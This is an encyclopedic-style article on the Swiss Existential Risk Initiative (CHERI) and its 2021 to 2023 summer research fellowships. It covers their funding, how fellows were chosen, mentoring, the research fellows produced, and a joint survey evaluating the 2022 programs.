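# The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) and its summer research programs, 2021 to 2023

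## How CHERI began in the Swiss effective altruism groups, and who paid for it

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI, after CH, the country code for Switzerland) was an organisation that paid students to spend a summer researching risks of worldwide catastrophe, with advice from more experienced people. It ran programs in the summers of 2021, 2022 and 2023. In April 2024 it became Pivotal Research and moved its fellowship to London, where it still runs. CHERI is unrelated to the computer architecture of the same name.

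An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if civilisation recovered. CHERI had "existential risk" in its name but mostly used "global catastrophic risk" to describe its work, which covered dangers including advanced AI and engineered pandemics.

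CHERI grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them, and that is partly organised in local and national groups. Many people in EA are longtermists, who give great moral weight to how the far future goes and so care a lot about catastrophes that could cut it short. Two university initiatives ran summer programs much like CHERI's: the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), whose fellowship later took the name ERA. In all these programs, fellows are people accepted to do a paid research project. Mentors are outside researchers or policy experts who advise fellows on the project's content, and research managers are staff who help with scope, progress and career plans.

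The main dates are these:

- April 2021: CHERI's founder receives a first grant, for a six-week program.
- Summer 2021: first program.
- Summer 2022: second program.
- 3 July to 27 August 2023: third program, eight weeks in Geneva, as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (2023) announced it.
- April 2024: Pivotal Research announces its new name and a summer fellowship in London.

### Nederlof, EA Geneva and the groups around it

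Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva, the city's effective altruism group, planned the first program for undergraduate and graduate students in Switzerland. An early version of *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes CHERI as "a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland", the national body. CHERI's stated aim was to draw students, researchers and professors into work on reducing global catastrophic risks by giving them skills, knowledge and a network.

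EA Switzerland's strategy for 2024 dates the founding of EA Geneva to 13 October 2015 and the start of EA Zurich to 2016. The two registered associations merged to form EA Switzerland, which EA Geneva now legally hosts. *Association Effective Altruism Geneva*, from Online Info .ch, lists EA Geneva as active in June 2026. One early grant went to Nederlof of EA Geneva and the next to EA Switzerland, which is consistent with this arrangement.

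According to EA Switzerland's *Effective Altruism Switzerland*, local groups in Basel, Bern, Geneva, Lausanne and Zurich make up the national network. Lausanne is an hour or less from Geneva along the lake and has EPFL, one of the country's two federal institutes of technology and an obvious place to look for technically trained students.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a separate organisation in Geneva that works on policy for reducing global catastrophic risks. Its co-founder Maxime Stauffer was previously at EA Geneva. Longterm Wiki records that he and Jan Pieter Snoeij, also of EA Geneva, received an $18,000 grant in January 2019 for research on how policymakers set priorities. EPFL's *Building Large Scale EA Projects in Switzerland* (2022) advertised a talk Stauffer gave in Lausanne in December 2022 on why the country should have more effective altruism projects. In March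 2026 the institute listed Nederlof, CHERI's founder, as president of its committee. These people were a small circle who knew each other's work, but none of this is evidence that the institute ran or funded CHERI.

The published grant records and the strategy don't show when CHERI became a separate legal entity. Its grants name Nederlof personally in April 2021, EA Switzerland that July, "CHERI / Naomi Nederlof" in May 2022, and the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative in May 2023. These names suggest that CHERI gradually separated from EA Switzerland, but the name on a grant is weak evidence of legal status. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *December 2021* that the same funder gave $305,000 to "EA Switzerland/PIBBSS Fellowship" in late 2021, though PIBBSS was a different summer fellowship, which brought people from other disciplines into AI safety. By 2024 EA Switzerland was listing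 Pivotal among the groups it supports, which suggests that the separation had happened by then.

### The two grants of 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a now-closed grant-making fund within EA Funds, funded the first summer. Its *May 2021* (2021) report covers 27 grants worth about $1.65 million, including $34,064 to Nederlof, about 2% of the total. Nederlof's grant was meant to support up to ten students for six weeks and help provide their stipends.

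Ozzie Gooen, a temporary "guest manager" at the fund, wrote up the reasons for the grant. Gooen considered it fairly safe in some ways, because EA Geneva had run in-person events without notable problems and seemed well able to run a program for ten students. Gooen also thought it fairly risky in other ways, because nobody had run this program before and planning was at an early stage. Some advisors, chiefly mentors for the students, had agreed to take part, but Nederlof still needed more, and Gooen used the write-up to ask readers to volunteer.

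Gooen worried more about finding suitable students than about logistics. SERI and other centres ran similar programs and took applicants from all over the world, so a Swiss program would draw on promising people at Swiss universities who were not going to one of the better-known programs. Gooen did not know how many such people there were.

The deciding factor was a shortage of places in other programs. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, had run a summer program with similar goals, but it was not running in 2021. Gooen thought the FHI program had been quite good, though smaller than ideal. If there were too few good programs, another was worth having despite its uncertain quality.

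It is reasonable to judge the likely value of a Geneva program partly by the quality of an Oxford one, but the two could differ in their mentors and students, which Gooen had flagged. In the same round, he called the fund's $60,000 grant for SERI "a fairly easy bet", citing senior mentors and glowing reviews from people close to the Stanford group. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the same fund's PIBBSS grant later that year, funded it mainly because of the mentors who were keen to take part. CHERI had no comparable list of mentors in spring 2021, but it asked for much less money, and Gooen expected little from the research itself. Student summer projects often did not seem directly useful to him, but he thought they could hint at better work to come. He hoped to learn from which students took part and what they produced, and thought it "could be terrific" if other cities with strong EA groups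 could copy the program.

Gooen also observed that EA Geneva had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, but that they typically left, largely because the longtermist organisations were elsewhere. EA work in Geneva tended to focus on the United Nations, which has one of its two main hubs there.

In 2024, EA Switzerland listed "low emigration" as a trait of the country. People who have settled there seem reluctant to leave, and in the movement's 2022 survey almost twice as many respondents lived in Switzerland as were born there. These are probably different people from the ones who leave. Engineers with jobs at Google or a bank stay because the pay and the standard of living are hard to match. People who want to research existential risk for a living leave because Switzerland has few employers for them. EA Switzerland blames a lack of local projects for the failure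 to draw people out of well-paid jobs. A summer program was one such project, but six weeks of stipends would not give anybody a reason to stay in Geneva afterward.

Demand was higher than Gooen had feared. The fund's next report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues), describes a further grant of $11,094, this time to EA Switzerland, for four extra students. Other summer programs had run out of room and referred these students to CHERI, which had told the students that it could take them but might not be able to pay them a stipend.

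Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, gave several reasons for paying. Bergal thought that because FHI's program had been cancelled, there might be too few summer places for students who could become very strong researchers. CHERI's program was so new that Bergal was unsure how good it was, but thought some students could learn and become more involved just from having a somewhat structured setting for research. Bergal also thought it would be bad if CHERI accepted some students without paying them, since this "could create an unhealthy dynamic for the program cohort".

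That last argument depends on what would have happened without the grant. CHERI had already told the four that they could come. If they had come anyway, the grant paid for equal treatment within a group doing the same work and added hardly any research. If some of them could not afford an unpaid summer, it also made their participation possible. Bergal did not say which was more likely. The referrals address only part of Gooen's worry. They show that more people wanted places than the established programs could hold, but not that Swiss universities alone could have filled a good program, and CHERI eventually looked beyond Switzerland for some of its candidates.

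The $34,064 grant comes to about $3,400 a student if all ten places were filled, and the $11,094 grant to about $2,800 a student. The larger grant was to run the program and help with stipends, while the smaller one covered stipends, work hours and the costs of a retreat. Ten students was the maximum, and with eight the larger grant would come to nearly $4,300 each. The additional students would probably cost less, since the program was already going ahead, but the fund published no breakdown for either grant. Over six weeks, $3,400 is about $570 a week per student for everything, which is not much in a country where EA Switzerland counts high living costs and expensive projects among the disadvantages.

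### The larger grants of 2022 and 2023

For the second summer, the fund granted CHERI $134,532 for the stipends of students at its "summer residence", three times the two 2021 grants combined. The fund decided on the grant in May 2022. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which lists the fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, records it in a single line. There is no write-up, so the fund has not said publicly whether the first summer answered Gooen's questions about the students and their work.

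The LTFF gave no reason for its biggest increase in support for CHERI, and it left other grants unexplained too. It paid out 327 grants in those sixteen months, and Bergal had already warned in the December 2021 report that more grants and limited staff time would mean one-sentence summaries for most of them. Soon after the increase, at the end of 2022, the fund raised its bar for funding when less money was available. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new bar, but they did not say which ones.

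The line covers stipends only. Someone must also have paid for staff and any rooms or housing the program used in 2022, but the fund's reports do not show who.

In May 2023 a larger funder took over when Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants to CHERI totalling $286,500 for its summer research fellowship. Its brief published explanation says the fellowship would support students researching global catastrophic risks, in line with the foundation's aim of growing the community of people who work on reducing them. The explanation doesn't give the size of each grant or the number of fellows, so the cost per student can't be calculated as it was for 2021. Applications for the 2023 fellowship had closed on 16 April, so CHERI was recruiting before the date on the grants, though it may have known by then that the money was coming.

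Open Philanthropy had already funded CHERI indirectly through the LTFF. It provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues. If that share applied equally to every grant, about $60,000 of CHERI's stipend money for 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Funder | Recipient as named | Amount | Stated use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | LTFF | Naomi Nederlof | $34,064 | Six-week program, up to ten students |
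| July 2021 | LTFF | EA Switzerland | $11,094 | Stipends, work hours and retreat costs for four extra students |
| May 2022 | LTFF | CHERI / Naomi Nederlof | $134,532 | Student stipends |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Swiss Existential Risk Initiative | $286,500 (two grants) | Summer research fellowship |

These grants total $466,190 over three summers, with more than three fifths of it for the last one. This was a modest budget for the field. According to its EA Forum entry, the Cambridge fellowship had received about $1.75 million from Open Philanthropy alone by December 2023, roughly six times what the foundation gave CHERI directly.

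## How fellows were recruited, chosen, mentored and paid

### Who could apply, and how they heard about the program

In 2021, anyone at a Swiss university could apply, as could Swiss students abroad and people starting or finishing their studies that year. CHERI later seems to have considered candidates from elsewhere in Europe, including the UK. Gooen's impression was that CHERI made this change after the LTFF decided on the first grant, because more people around the world wanted a summer place than expected. The wider rules made the program easier to fill but did not answer Gooen's question about Swiss students.

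CHERI does not appear to have published a headcount for 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund's two grants for that summer covered at most fourteen students. The EA Forum lists posts by three people from that summer, which is only a minimum for the size of the group.

In 2022 CHERI chose 21 fellows from about 80 applications. It advertised in the movement's Slack groups, in personal messages, at SERI's conference that February and in Swiss university newsletters. It did not advertise on Facebook, according to Nederlof, who corrected a published comparison of the Stanford, Swiss and Cambridge programs that had listed Facebook among CHERI's channels.

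According to Nederlof, most applicants who were unfamiliar with existential risk research had found the program through university newsletters. This makes sense because these newsletters also reach students who have never heard of EA, while people in an EA Slack group are usually already interested in it.

CHERI's eligibility rules for 2022 were probably at least as open as they had become by the end of 2021, since advertising at a Stanford conference would make little sense for a program that required a Swiss connection. The comparison did not include the 2022 rules.

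### Selection in 2022, and the places for newcomers

Applicants in 2022 went through two rounds. In the first, they sent either a one-page project or five questions they might research. In the second, they had an interview and filled in a survey about the quality of their reasoning, which included a short essay.

The choice in the first round probably helped people who were new to the subject. A curious outsider can come up with five questions, but it is hard to write a good page about a project without knowing what others have already done. CHERI did not give this as its reason, but it fits with the fact that the organisers then picked some fellows because they knew less than the others about existential risk and EA.

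Nederlof thought newcomers to the field might be the "high-risk/high-reward" applicants. The argument was about counterfactual impact, meaning what the program changes compared with what would have happened without it. An applicant already committed to the field will probably stay in it without a place at CHERI and has a better chance of getting into a similar program, while a newcomer might otherwise never enter the field.

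Suppose, using invented numbers, that CHERI raises a committed applicant's chance of ending up in work on existential risk from 80% to 85%, and a newcomer's from 5% to 15%. The newcomer is then the better choice by this measure, because the place adds ten percentage points rather than five. But CHERI would have to take ten such newcomers, on average, to gain one extra person for the field, and more than eight of the ten would do something else. If the program raised a newcomer's chance by only two points, the committed applicant would be the better choice. Nobody running a young program could have known in advance which estimate for newcomers was closer to the truth.

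The calculation also counts everyone who enters the field as equally useful. A committed applicant may do better research during the summer and be ready for a job sooner than a newcomer, who has to spend part of an eight-week project learning the basics.

Nederlof's point about similar programs is weaker than it looks. If CHERI turns down a committed applicant who then gets into the Cambridge program, that person takes a place someone else would have had, since Cambridge had about 650 applications for 24 places. The total number of places stays the same, so each one that goes to a newcomer leaves one fewer for people who are already committed. The person who loses out is probably someone further down the list who just misses a place, rather than the strong applicant CHERI turned down. The fair comparison is therefore between the newcomer and that marginal applicant. The newcomer could easily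 still be the better choice, but by a smaller margin than if the alternative were someone sure of a place elsewhere.

A little outside evidence supports the policy. The University of Chicago had its own existential risk fellowship in summer 2022, advertised only to its students, and about two thirds of the fellows were new to EA or existential risk. The organiser reported that fellows who had not known about existential risk came to see work on it as dramatically more important. Many also wrote that they intended to work on related topics, which they had not said at the start. CHERI hoped for roughly this result. But what fellows write after a summer they enjoyed is a poor guide to their jobs five years later, and the organiser gave no figures for the change.

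Nederlof did not say how many of the 21 places went to newcomers. The policy differed from CHERI's approach in July 2021, when it took four students referred by programs with less room. Those students had presumably applied to the other programs, so they already knew something about the field.

### The 2022 program beside Stanford's and Cambridge's

CHERI was the smallest of the three programs in 2022 and by far the easiest to get into.

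| Summer 2022 | CHERI | SERI (Stanford) | CERI (Cambridge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Applications | About 80 | About 325 | About 650 |
| Places | 21 | 33 | 24 |
| Acceptance rate | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| Time in person | Opening week and closing weekend; other meetings optional | 12 fellows in person and 21 remote, with one week for everybody together | Whole program, with shared housing and office |
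| Mentor matching | By the team, from fellows' preferences and its own network | By managers for each field, in ways that varied between fellows | By leads for each field, before the program started |
| Stipend | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) | $7,500 | £5,600 (about $7,060) |

CHERI had 27% of the places in the three programs but less than 8% of the applications. Some people may have applied to more than one program, so the total number of applications may exceed the number of applicants. CHERI received fewer than four applications for each place, compared with almost ten at Stanford and 27 at Cambridge, so its organisers probably couldn't be as selective. This doesn't prove that its fellows were weaker, since a small pool can contain many good people.

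The other two programs, SERI and CERI, also chose fellows differently. SERI asked for short written answers and no project proposal. A program coordinator and the manager for the applicant's field assessed the answers, and the manager then interviewed the applicant. CERI began with an essay that took about two hours. Two people assessed each application without knowing whose it was, and interviews followed. At that rate, 650 applicants for 24 places would have spent about 1,300 hours on essays. CHERI required less in its first round, which made it easier for an unsure student to apply.

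### Mentors

In 2022, CHERI's team matched fellows with mentors by asking the fellows what they wanted and searching its own network. SERI and CERI gave this job to staff who each covered one field, such as AI or pandemics, and who would be expected to know the researchers in it. A general team can do just as well in fields where it has contacts, but has a harder time when a fellow wants to work on something else. Finding mentors had been difficult from the beginning, and Nederlof was still looking for them when the LTFF approved the first grant. In the survey that fellows of all three programs answered that summer, CHERI's mentors got slightly lower ratings on average than the others.

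Fellows' acknowledgements from 2021 identify two of the mentors. Rémi T, an economics student who wrote *Catastrophic rectangles* (2021), a visual guide to comparing risks, thanked Florian Habermacher as "my CHERI mentor" and the other summer researchers for their feedback. CHERI assigned François Jaquet to a fellow who wrote about the ethics of giving advanced AI the right values, and the two had a video call every week. The fellow found the calls and Jaquet's feedback very valuable, partly because they had started with only a few dozen hours of background in metaethics, the philosophical study of what morality is, and about as little in the study of advanced AI. Six weeks of funding allowed for about six weekly calls, so a mentor of this kind could guide a project but not supervise it from day to day.

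Fellows could also work with people in other programs, which gave them a way to get advice from outside CHERI's network. Rémi T and a Stanford fellow wrote together about how economists could help prevent pandemics, and they thanked both Habermacher and David Manheim, who was presumably the Stanford fellow's mentor. The Long-Term Future Fund had given Manheim $80,000 that spring to study the structure of risks from AI, in the same round as Nederlof's first grant.

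In the information it supplied for the three-program comparison, CHERI did not name its 2022 mentors or say whether it paid them. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (2022) did pay mentors, offering £40 an hour over the ten weeks in its form for prospective mentors. At an hour a week, that would come to £400 for each fellow, compared with the fellow's stipend of £5,600. If CHERI struggled to find mentors, it was more likely because it had too few contacts or researchers had too little time than because of the cost of paying them.

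### Eight days in person and a higher stipend

The 2022 program ran mostly remotely from 4 July to 28 August. Fellows met in person for the first week, 4 to 8 July, and the closing weekend, 26 to 28 August. In between, they could meet to work at two optional "coworkathons", and a small group was arranging to stay somewhere together.

CHERI wanted to test whether some time in person would bring most of the benefits of a whole summer in one place. An opening week lets fellows get to know each other before they start working alone, which should make it easier to ask for help later. The format also saved CHERI a lot of money, because Switzerland is expensive and CHERI paid for travel and accommodation only around the in-person event. Cambridge, by comparison, housed its fellows in a college and fed them for ten weeks. CHERI's fellows had to find and pay for their own housing for most of the summer.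 The survey results on the format were fairly positive.

CHERI at first planned to pay much less, but raised its stipend to match those at Stanford (SERI) and Cambridge (CERI). It paid CHF 6,000 over eight weeks, or about $750 a week, which was the same as Stanford and slightly more than Cambridge's roughly $706. Cambridge's fellows were still better off because they also got free food and housing. Of the fellows in the three programs who answered the survey's question about pay, all but two were happy with it, and many said it was more than enough or more than they had expected.

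Twenty-one stipends of about $6,000 come to $126,000, a little less than the LTFF's May 2022 grant for stipends, so that grant could have paid for all of them. The first grants came to so little per student that the 2021 stipends must have been far smaller, unless CHERI had other money.

### Summer 2023 in Geneva

CHERI dropped the partly remote format for its third program and required fellows to do full-time research in Geneva for all eight weeks. Fellows would share an office at what CHERI called a policy hub, have access to the United Nations library, and hear talks by researchers from across Europe.

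The location influenced which projects CHERI wanted. It was "particularly eager" to have fellows working on governance, meaning the laws, institutions and international agreements that might reduce catastrophic risks, because it had close connections with policy organisations. It did not name them, but Geneva has many, and a student of international agreements can learn things by talking to people there that would be hard to find out in Lausanne or Zurich. Being near the UN helps much less with machine learning experiments. CHERI still welcomed technical projects and expected several fellows to have them.

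The entry rules no longer mentioned Switzerland, except to require fellows to spend the summer there. Students in any discipline could apply, from bachelor's to doctoral level, as could people starting their studies in 2023 and those who had graduated within the past year. CHERI offered help with short-stay visas, which suggests it expected applicants from outside Europe.

The application was fairly light again. Candidates first did a few short tasks that took 60 to 90 minutes. Those who got through had a 20-minute interview in the week of 24 April, and CHERI planned to send decisions by 28 April, twelve days after the deadline. It also offered earlier decisions to people who needed them. The EA Forum announcement is dated 27 March, so anyone who first heard of the fellowship there had just under three weeks to apply.

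CHERI asked for analytical ability and "a genuine interest in understanding and mitigating existential risks", but not previous experience in the field. It said that many excellent candidates hesitate to apply, and told people who were unsure to apply anyway. Newcomers could therefore have got in, but CHERI did not say whether it would deliberately select some again. Requiring two months in Geneva may also have put off mildly curious students, who could have joined the 2022 program without spending most of the summer away from home.

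The stipend was $5,500, about $500 less than the year before, but CHERI now also offered free accommodation for the whole program and help with travel costs. Eight weeks of housing in Geneva is worth far more than $500, so the overall offer was better, and it must have cost CHERI more per fellow. How much more is hard to say, because CHERI did not announce how many places it had. It promised mentorship from "experienced researchers" without naming any, and did not mention research managers.

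## What the fellows produced, and what the 2022 survey shows about the program's effects

### The research

The EA Forum groups posts connected with CHERI and its successor under the heading *Pivotal Research*. In seven of these posts, the writers say the work came out of a CHERI summer. Three fellows wrote four of them in 2021, and two fellows wrote the other three from their work in 2022. The heading also includes a long list of ways to improve decision-making in institutions, which Tao posted in November 2022, but its inclusion doesn't show that it came from the program. None of the posts from 2023 contains research from that summer.

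Five people are a small share of the fellows, since CHERI took 21 in 2022 alone. Others may have published elsewhere or decided their work wasn't worth posting. The posts give some idea of what fellows worked on, but their quality is probably not typical.

The longest of the 2021 posts is *How can economists best contribute to pandemic prevention* (2021), by Rémi T of CHERI and Siméon of SERI, mentored by Habermacher and Manheim. They judged the field on three criteria popular in EA: its scale, how few people work on it and how solvable its problems are. To see how crowded it was, they searched a database of academic publications for economics papers on epidemics. Covid had led to a surge in papers, but only about one in three recent articles seemed somewhat relevant to preparing for future pandemics. They first guessed that 10 to 50 economists would be working on preparedness in five years,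 and later raised this to about 100.

Their case that economists could make a difference relied on a comparison with climate change. Both problems are global, involve a real chance of catastrophe and need international agreements, and economists have made important contributions to climate policy. The comparison shows that economists can help with a problem of this kind, but not that they would help with this one. The rest of the post lists open questions, such as how to measure the benefits of risky experiments on viruses, and whether insurance that pays out early in an outbreak would make governments respond faster. Several of the questions came from Manheim's list of project ideas. Rémi T and Siméon concluded that most economics students should seriously consider the field, but stressed that they were very early in their careers and probably wrong about some things.

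The fellow whom Jaquet mentored in 2021 asked which questions in moral philosophy matter for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems across about as wide a range of fields as humans can. Aligning it means making it share human values. The fellow mostly produced a research agenda, but also defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that greater intelligence does not automatically bring better goals. Someone who rejects this thesis might build a very intelligent system, leave it to work out morality for itself and expect it to behave well. That plan works only if the system finds the moral truth and if knowing the moral truth is enough to make any agent act on it. The fellow thought nobody should be confident enough in the second condition to take the risk.

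The fellow also rejected two extremes. If the creators of the first AGI permanently fixed their own values in it, they might lock in mistakes that people would later want to correct. If they deliberately left it unaligned, hoping it would be a worthy successor to humanity, it might take over and care about nobody else. The fellow preferred to start from the best values people have now and leave room to improve them. This is sensible but very general, and it doesn't explain how anyone would tell whether a change in values was an improvement.

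Another 2021 fellow used decision theory to ask how ambiguity aversion affects the choice to work on existential risk. A situation is ambiguous if nobody can assign objective probabilities to the outcomes, and many people dislike that. They would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mix. In the fellow's model, a person considers a whole set of plausible probabilities and values an action as

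α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value),

where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more pessimistic people. The fellow compared work on existential risk with a nearer-term charitable project, giving a good long-term future a value of 100 and the nearer project a value of 1.

| What the person is sure of | Value of choosing risk work | Value of choosing the nearer project |
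| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk work would prevent catastrophe, though it may be unnecessary | 100 either way | 1 if risk work was necessary, 101 if not |
| Catastrophe will happen without risk work, though the work may fail | 100 if the work succeeds, 0 if it fails | 1 either way |

In the first case, an ambiguity-averse person picks risk work, which guarantees 100. In the second, the nearer project guarantees 1, so the fellow concluded that such a person would pick it instead. The fellow thought the second case was more realistic, because people can more plausibly be sure that a measure is necessary than that it will be enough. If so, ambiguity aversion pushes people away from work on existential risk.

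The second result can require extreme pessimism, though. If the person has no idea whether the work will succeed, so that the plausible probabilities run from 0 to 1, the formula gives risk work a value of 100 × (1 − α), which is below 1 only if α is above 0.99. In the first case, with the same ignorance about whether the work is necessary, an α just above 0.01 is enough to favour risk work. The fellow's conclusion is more plausible for people who think they have little chance of making the difference themselves. If they put the probability of success between 0 and 2%, they will choose the nearer project when α is above 0.5.

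In *Security Among The Stars* (2023), a paper from the 2022 program, Christopher Lankhof asked whether settling other planets would make human extinction less likely. Lankhof examined each of the main hazards, how disasters might spread between settlements, and indirect effects such as new technology. Settlement would help against a supervolcano but not against rogue AI. A settlement that still depended on supplies from Earth could also die out after a catastrophe that never touched it directly. Making settlements robust costs money, so there is a trade-off between safety and economic viability. Lankhof expected people to go to space anyway, for profit, adventure and national pride, and concluded that those worried about existential risk should try to influence how this happens while the plans are at an early stage.

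One reader objected that very good shelters on Earth would probably be far cheaper and have most of the same benefits. Another replied that shelters are easy to compromise, since one careless resident could let a pathogen in, while distance keeps a space settlement isolated. Lankhof agreed that shelters might offer similar protection, and said the essay covered them only briefly because few people are excited about building them. That is a reason to expect more effort to go into settlements, but it doesn't help a funder choose between the two.

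The other 2022 fellow on the list, whose mentor was Joseph Levin, wrote about the risks of governing space badly and about the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would avoid irreversible steps while it worked out what it values. The fellow saw a paradox in this idea, because preventing everyone from taking irreversible steps, such as sending self-replicating probes to other galaxies, might require a world authority so powerful that it could itself fix humanity's values permanently.

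The fellow had spent much of the program on a research agenda for the Space Futures Initiative and had planned a longer series of posts, but later gave up on the series and in July 2023 published the drafts as they were. Lankhof's essay appeared on the forum in November 2023, more than a year after the program. Anyone judging the 2022 program by its forum posts in autumn 2022 would have missed all three. Most of the posts from both years collect questions and arguments without reaching many firm conclusions, which is roughly what Gooen had expected from student projects when he recommended the first grant.

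### How the joint survey worked

Gooen and Bergal had hoped that the program would help people become good researchers. The most detailed evidence on this is the Joint ERI Survey (JERIS), which covered the fellows of the Stanford, Swiss and Cambridge existential risk initiatives in summer 2022. The idea came up in a meeting with Nederlof at an EA conference in London that year. Representatives of the three programs agreed on common questions, and fellows answered questionnaires at the beginning, middle and end of the summer. The survey's organiser, who published the results in September 2022, had been involved with the Cambridge initiative for a year and had helped design its application process, but did not run its program from day to day.

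The programs had 78 fellows in total. Of these, 68 answered at least one questionnaire and 50 answered the last one. To measure change, the organiser needed to match each fellow's first and last answers, and could do this for only 25 people. Only 20 completed all three questionnaires.

Part of the problem was anonymity. The organisers worried that fellows would hold back if they could be identified, and in such small groups, a fellow's program, research area and gender were often enough to identify them. So the organisers asked fellows to make up an identifier from personal details and enter it on each questionnaire. Some fellows couldn't reproduce theirs, and in two cases two sets of answers had the same identifier, so all four sets had to be thrown out. Only the last questionnaire asked which program a fellow was in, so the earlier answers of anyone who skipped it can't be used to compare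 CHERI with the other programs.

### What changed over the summer

At the start of the program, fellows estimated on average a probability of about 0.8 that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average did not measurably rise by the end, but it could have risen by at most 0.2. The program could help most of these fellows with skills and contacts, but could do little to persuade them to pursue such a career.

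Fellows also rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would feel taking on a research project of at least a year with a mentor's help. The average stayed about the same, with many fellows becoming slightly more comfortable and a few much less so. The organisers asked the same about entrepreneurial projects, such as starting an organisation or running a large event. In all three programs, comfort with these projects rose more than comfort with research, although the programs taught research. The organiser suggested that young people may get a little more comfortable with everything as they gain experience.

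Fellows were more positive when asked directly about skills. Their average rating was 5.7, on a scale where 5 meant the research skills they would expect to gain from an academic internship of similar length. They also named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the summer, along with networking and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs.

A reader of the results found it odd that fellows believed they had learned to do research but felt no more comfortable doing it. The organiser suggested that fellows might have become more competent but also discovered how hard research is, so their confidence didn't rise. The organiser also suggested that they might have learned little and rated the training highly because they wanted the summer to have been worthwhile. Many had also started out very comfortable, which left less room for improvement. The survey can't distinguish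 between these explanations. The organiser and the reader agreed that the next step would be to ask the mentors, who see the work and have less reason to overstate the fellows' progress.

The figure of 5.7 also depends on what fellows imagined an academic internship to be like, since some had presumably never done one. Even at face value, it means the programs were only slightly better than an ordinary internship at teaching research. Many fellows would otherwise have spent the summer on something else. When the organisers asked what they would have done without a place, the most common answers included an internship unrelated to EA or existential risk, research or study on their own, and nothing related to their careers.

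### CHERI's fellows compared with the others

CHERI's fellows were less committed to careers in existential risk than fellows in the other programs, by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. Their estimates of how likely they were to work in the field also changed more over the summer. Four reported becoming much less likely to do so, while the largest increase in any program also came from a CHERI fellow. If each program supplied matched answers in proportion to its size, only about seven of the 25 came from CHERI, so these five people could be most of the Swiss group, and one or two more replies could have changed the results.

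A fall in commitment can be good for a fellow who learns in eight weeks that this work doesn't suit them. But Nederlof's argument for admitting newcomers relied on the program making some of them more likely to enter the field, and it is not encouraging that there were four large falls and one large rise. The survey also did not identify which fellows were newcomers, so the falls could have come from people who were fairly committed at the start.

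The organiser suggested several reasons for CHERI's lower starting point. With so few applicants, CHERI may not have had enough committed people to choose from. It may have reached less committed parts of the EA community, or SERI and CERI may have given more weight to commitment when choosing fellows. Nederlof accepted that the small number of applicants could be part of the explanation, but also pointed to the places for newcomers.

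These explanations predict different patterns of answers. If CHERI had run short of committed applicants, its fellows would probably all have been somewhat less committed than fellows elsewhere. If it had reserved places for newcomers, it should have had one group about as committed as fellows elsewhere and another much less committed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two thirds of its fellows started at 0.8 and one third at 0.4. The average would be about 0.67, even though most of the group was as committed as the fellows in Cambridge. There are too few matched answers to tell the two patterns apart reliably. Nederlof's explanation is more credible because she knew how CHERI had chosen its fellows, but without the number of newcomers it is impossible to say how much of the gap it explains.

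The University of Chicago's results with newcomers look much better than CHERI's. A member of the Cambridge team told the Chicago organiser that CERI, because it had so many applicants, may have selected more heavily for people who were already engaged, leaving less room for change. This explanation fits Cambridge well but does not account for the declines at CHERI, which also took newcomers.

The different questions may explain more. Chicago used its own form and had started before its organiser heard about the joint survey. Its big increase was in how important fellows thought the work was, whereas the JERIS question was about how likely they were to do it for five years. A student can become convinced that preventing pandemics is extremely important and also discover that they don't want to work on it. Even the Chicago fellows who wrote that they intended to work on related topics were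 committing to much less than five years in a job.

CHERI's mentor ratings were slightly lower for both usefulness and friendliness, and they varied a lot. The usefulness scores from all three programs fell into two clusters, possibly because of the scale's wording. The lowest score, 1, was labelled "not very useful", which the organiser later called a mistake because it was too polite. One fellow might have given a 1 to a slightly disappointing mentor, while another would have reserved it for a useless one.

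Three CHERI fellows estimated they had lost between 30 and 100 hours to organisational problems, or about 9% to 31% of an eight-week program at 40 hours a week. All three seemed to have enjoyed the program otherwise. The organiser thought some people might have misread the question and counted every hour they could have saved in perfect circumstances. A Cambridge fellow claimed to have lost 200 hours but still gave the program 7 out of 10 for enjoyment.

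### Meeting in person for part of the summer

The survey gives some support to CHERI's idea that a little time in person would be nearly as good as a whole summer together. Fellows who spent all or part of the program in person said they would feel comfortable asking about ten other fellows for a career favour, such as an introduction or comments on a draft, compared with about four for fully remote fellows. Remote fellows also expected to stay in touch with about two people, compared with about five for the others, and felt much less part of a community. Partly and fully in-person fellows gave similar answers to these questions, though the fully in-person fellows enjoyed their summer more, by about one point out of ten.

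Except at Stanford, each program used a single format, so comparing partly in-person fellows with fully in-person ones mostly means comparing CHERI with CERI. The two programs also differed in selection, length and housing, and CERI's fellows might have enjoyed themselves just as much in another format.

The disadvantage of being fully remote is easier to believe, because the gap is large and has an obvious cause. But Stanford's remote fellows could join a week together in person, so those who never met anyone may have been less interested in making contacts, or too busy with other things. CHERI had reason, on this evidence, to be satisfied with its cheaper format, but in 2023 it brought everyone to Geneva for the whole summer.

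### Why the survey can't show what the programs caused

The survey answers are fellows' own judgements, mostly given in the last days of a paid summer they had enjoyed. Fellows who liked the organisers could have rated their research skills more highly even if those skills had not changed. Their career forecasts are also uncertain, because a 21-year-old can sincerely expect to spend five years working on existential risk and then find no job in it.

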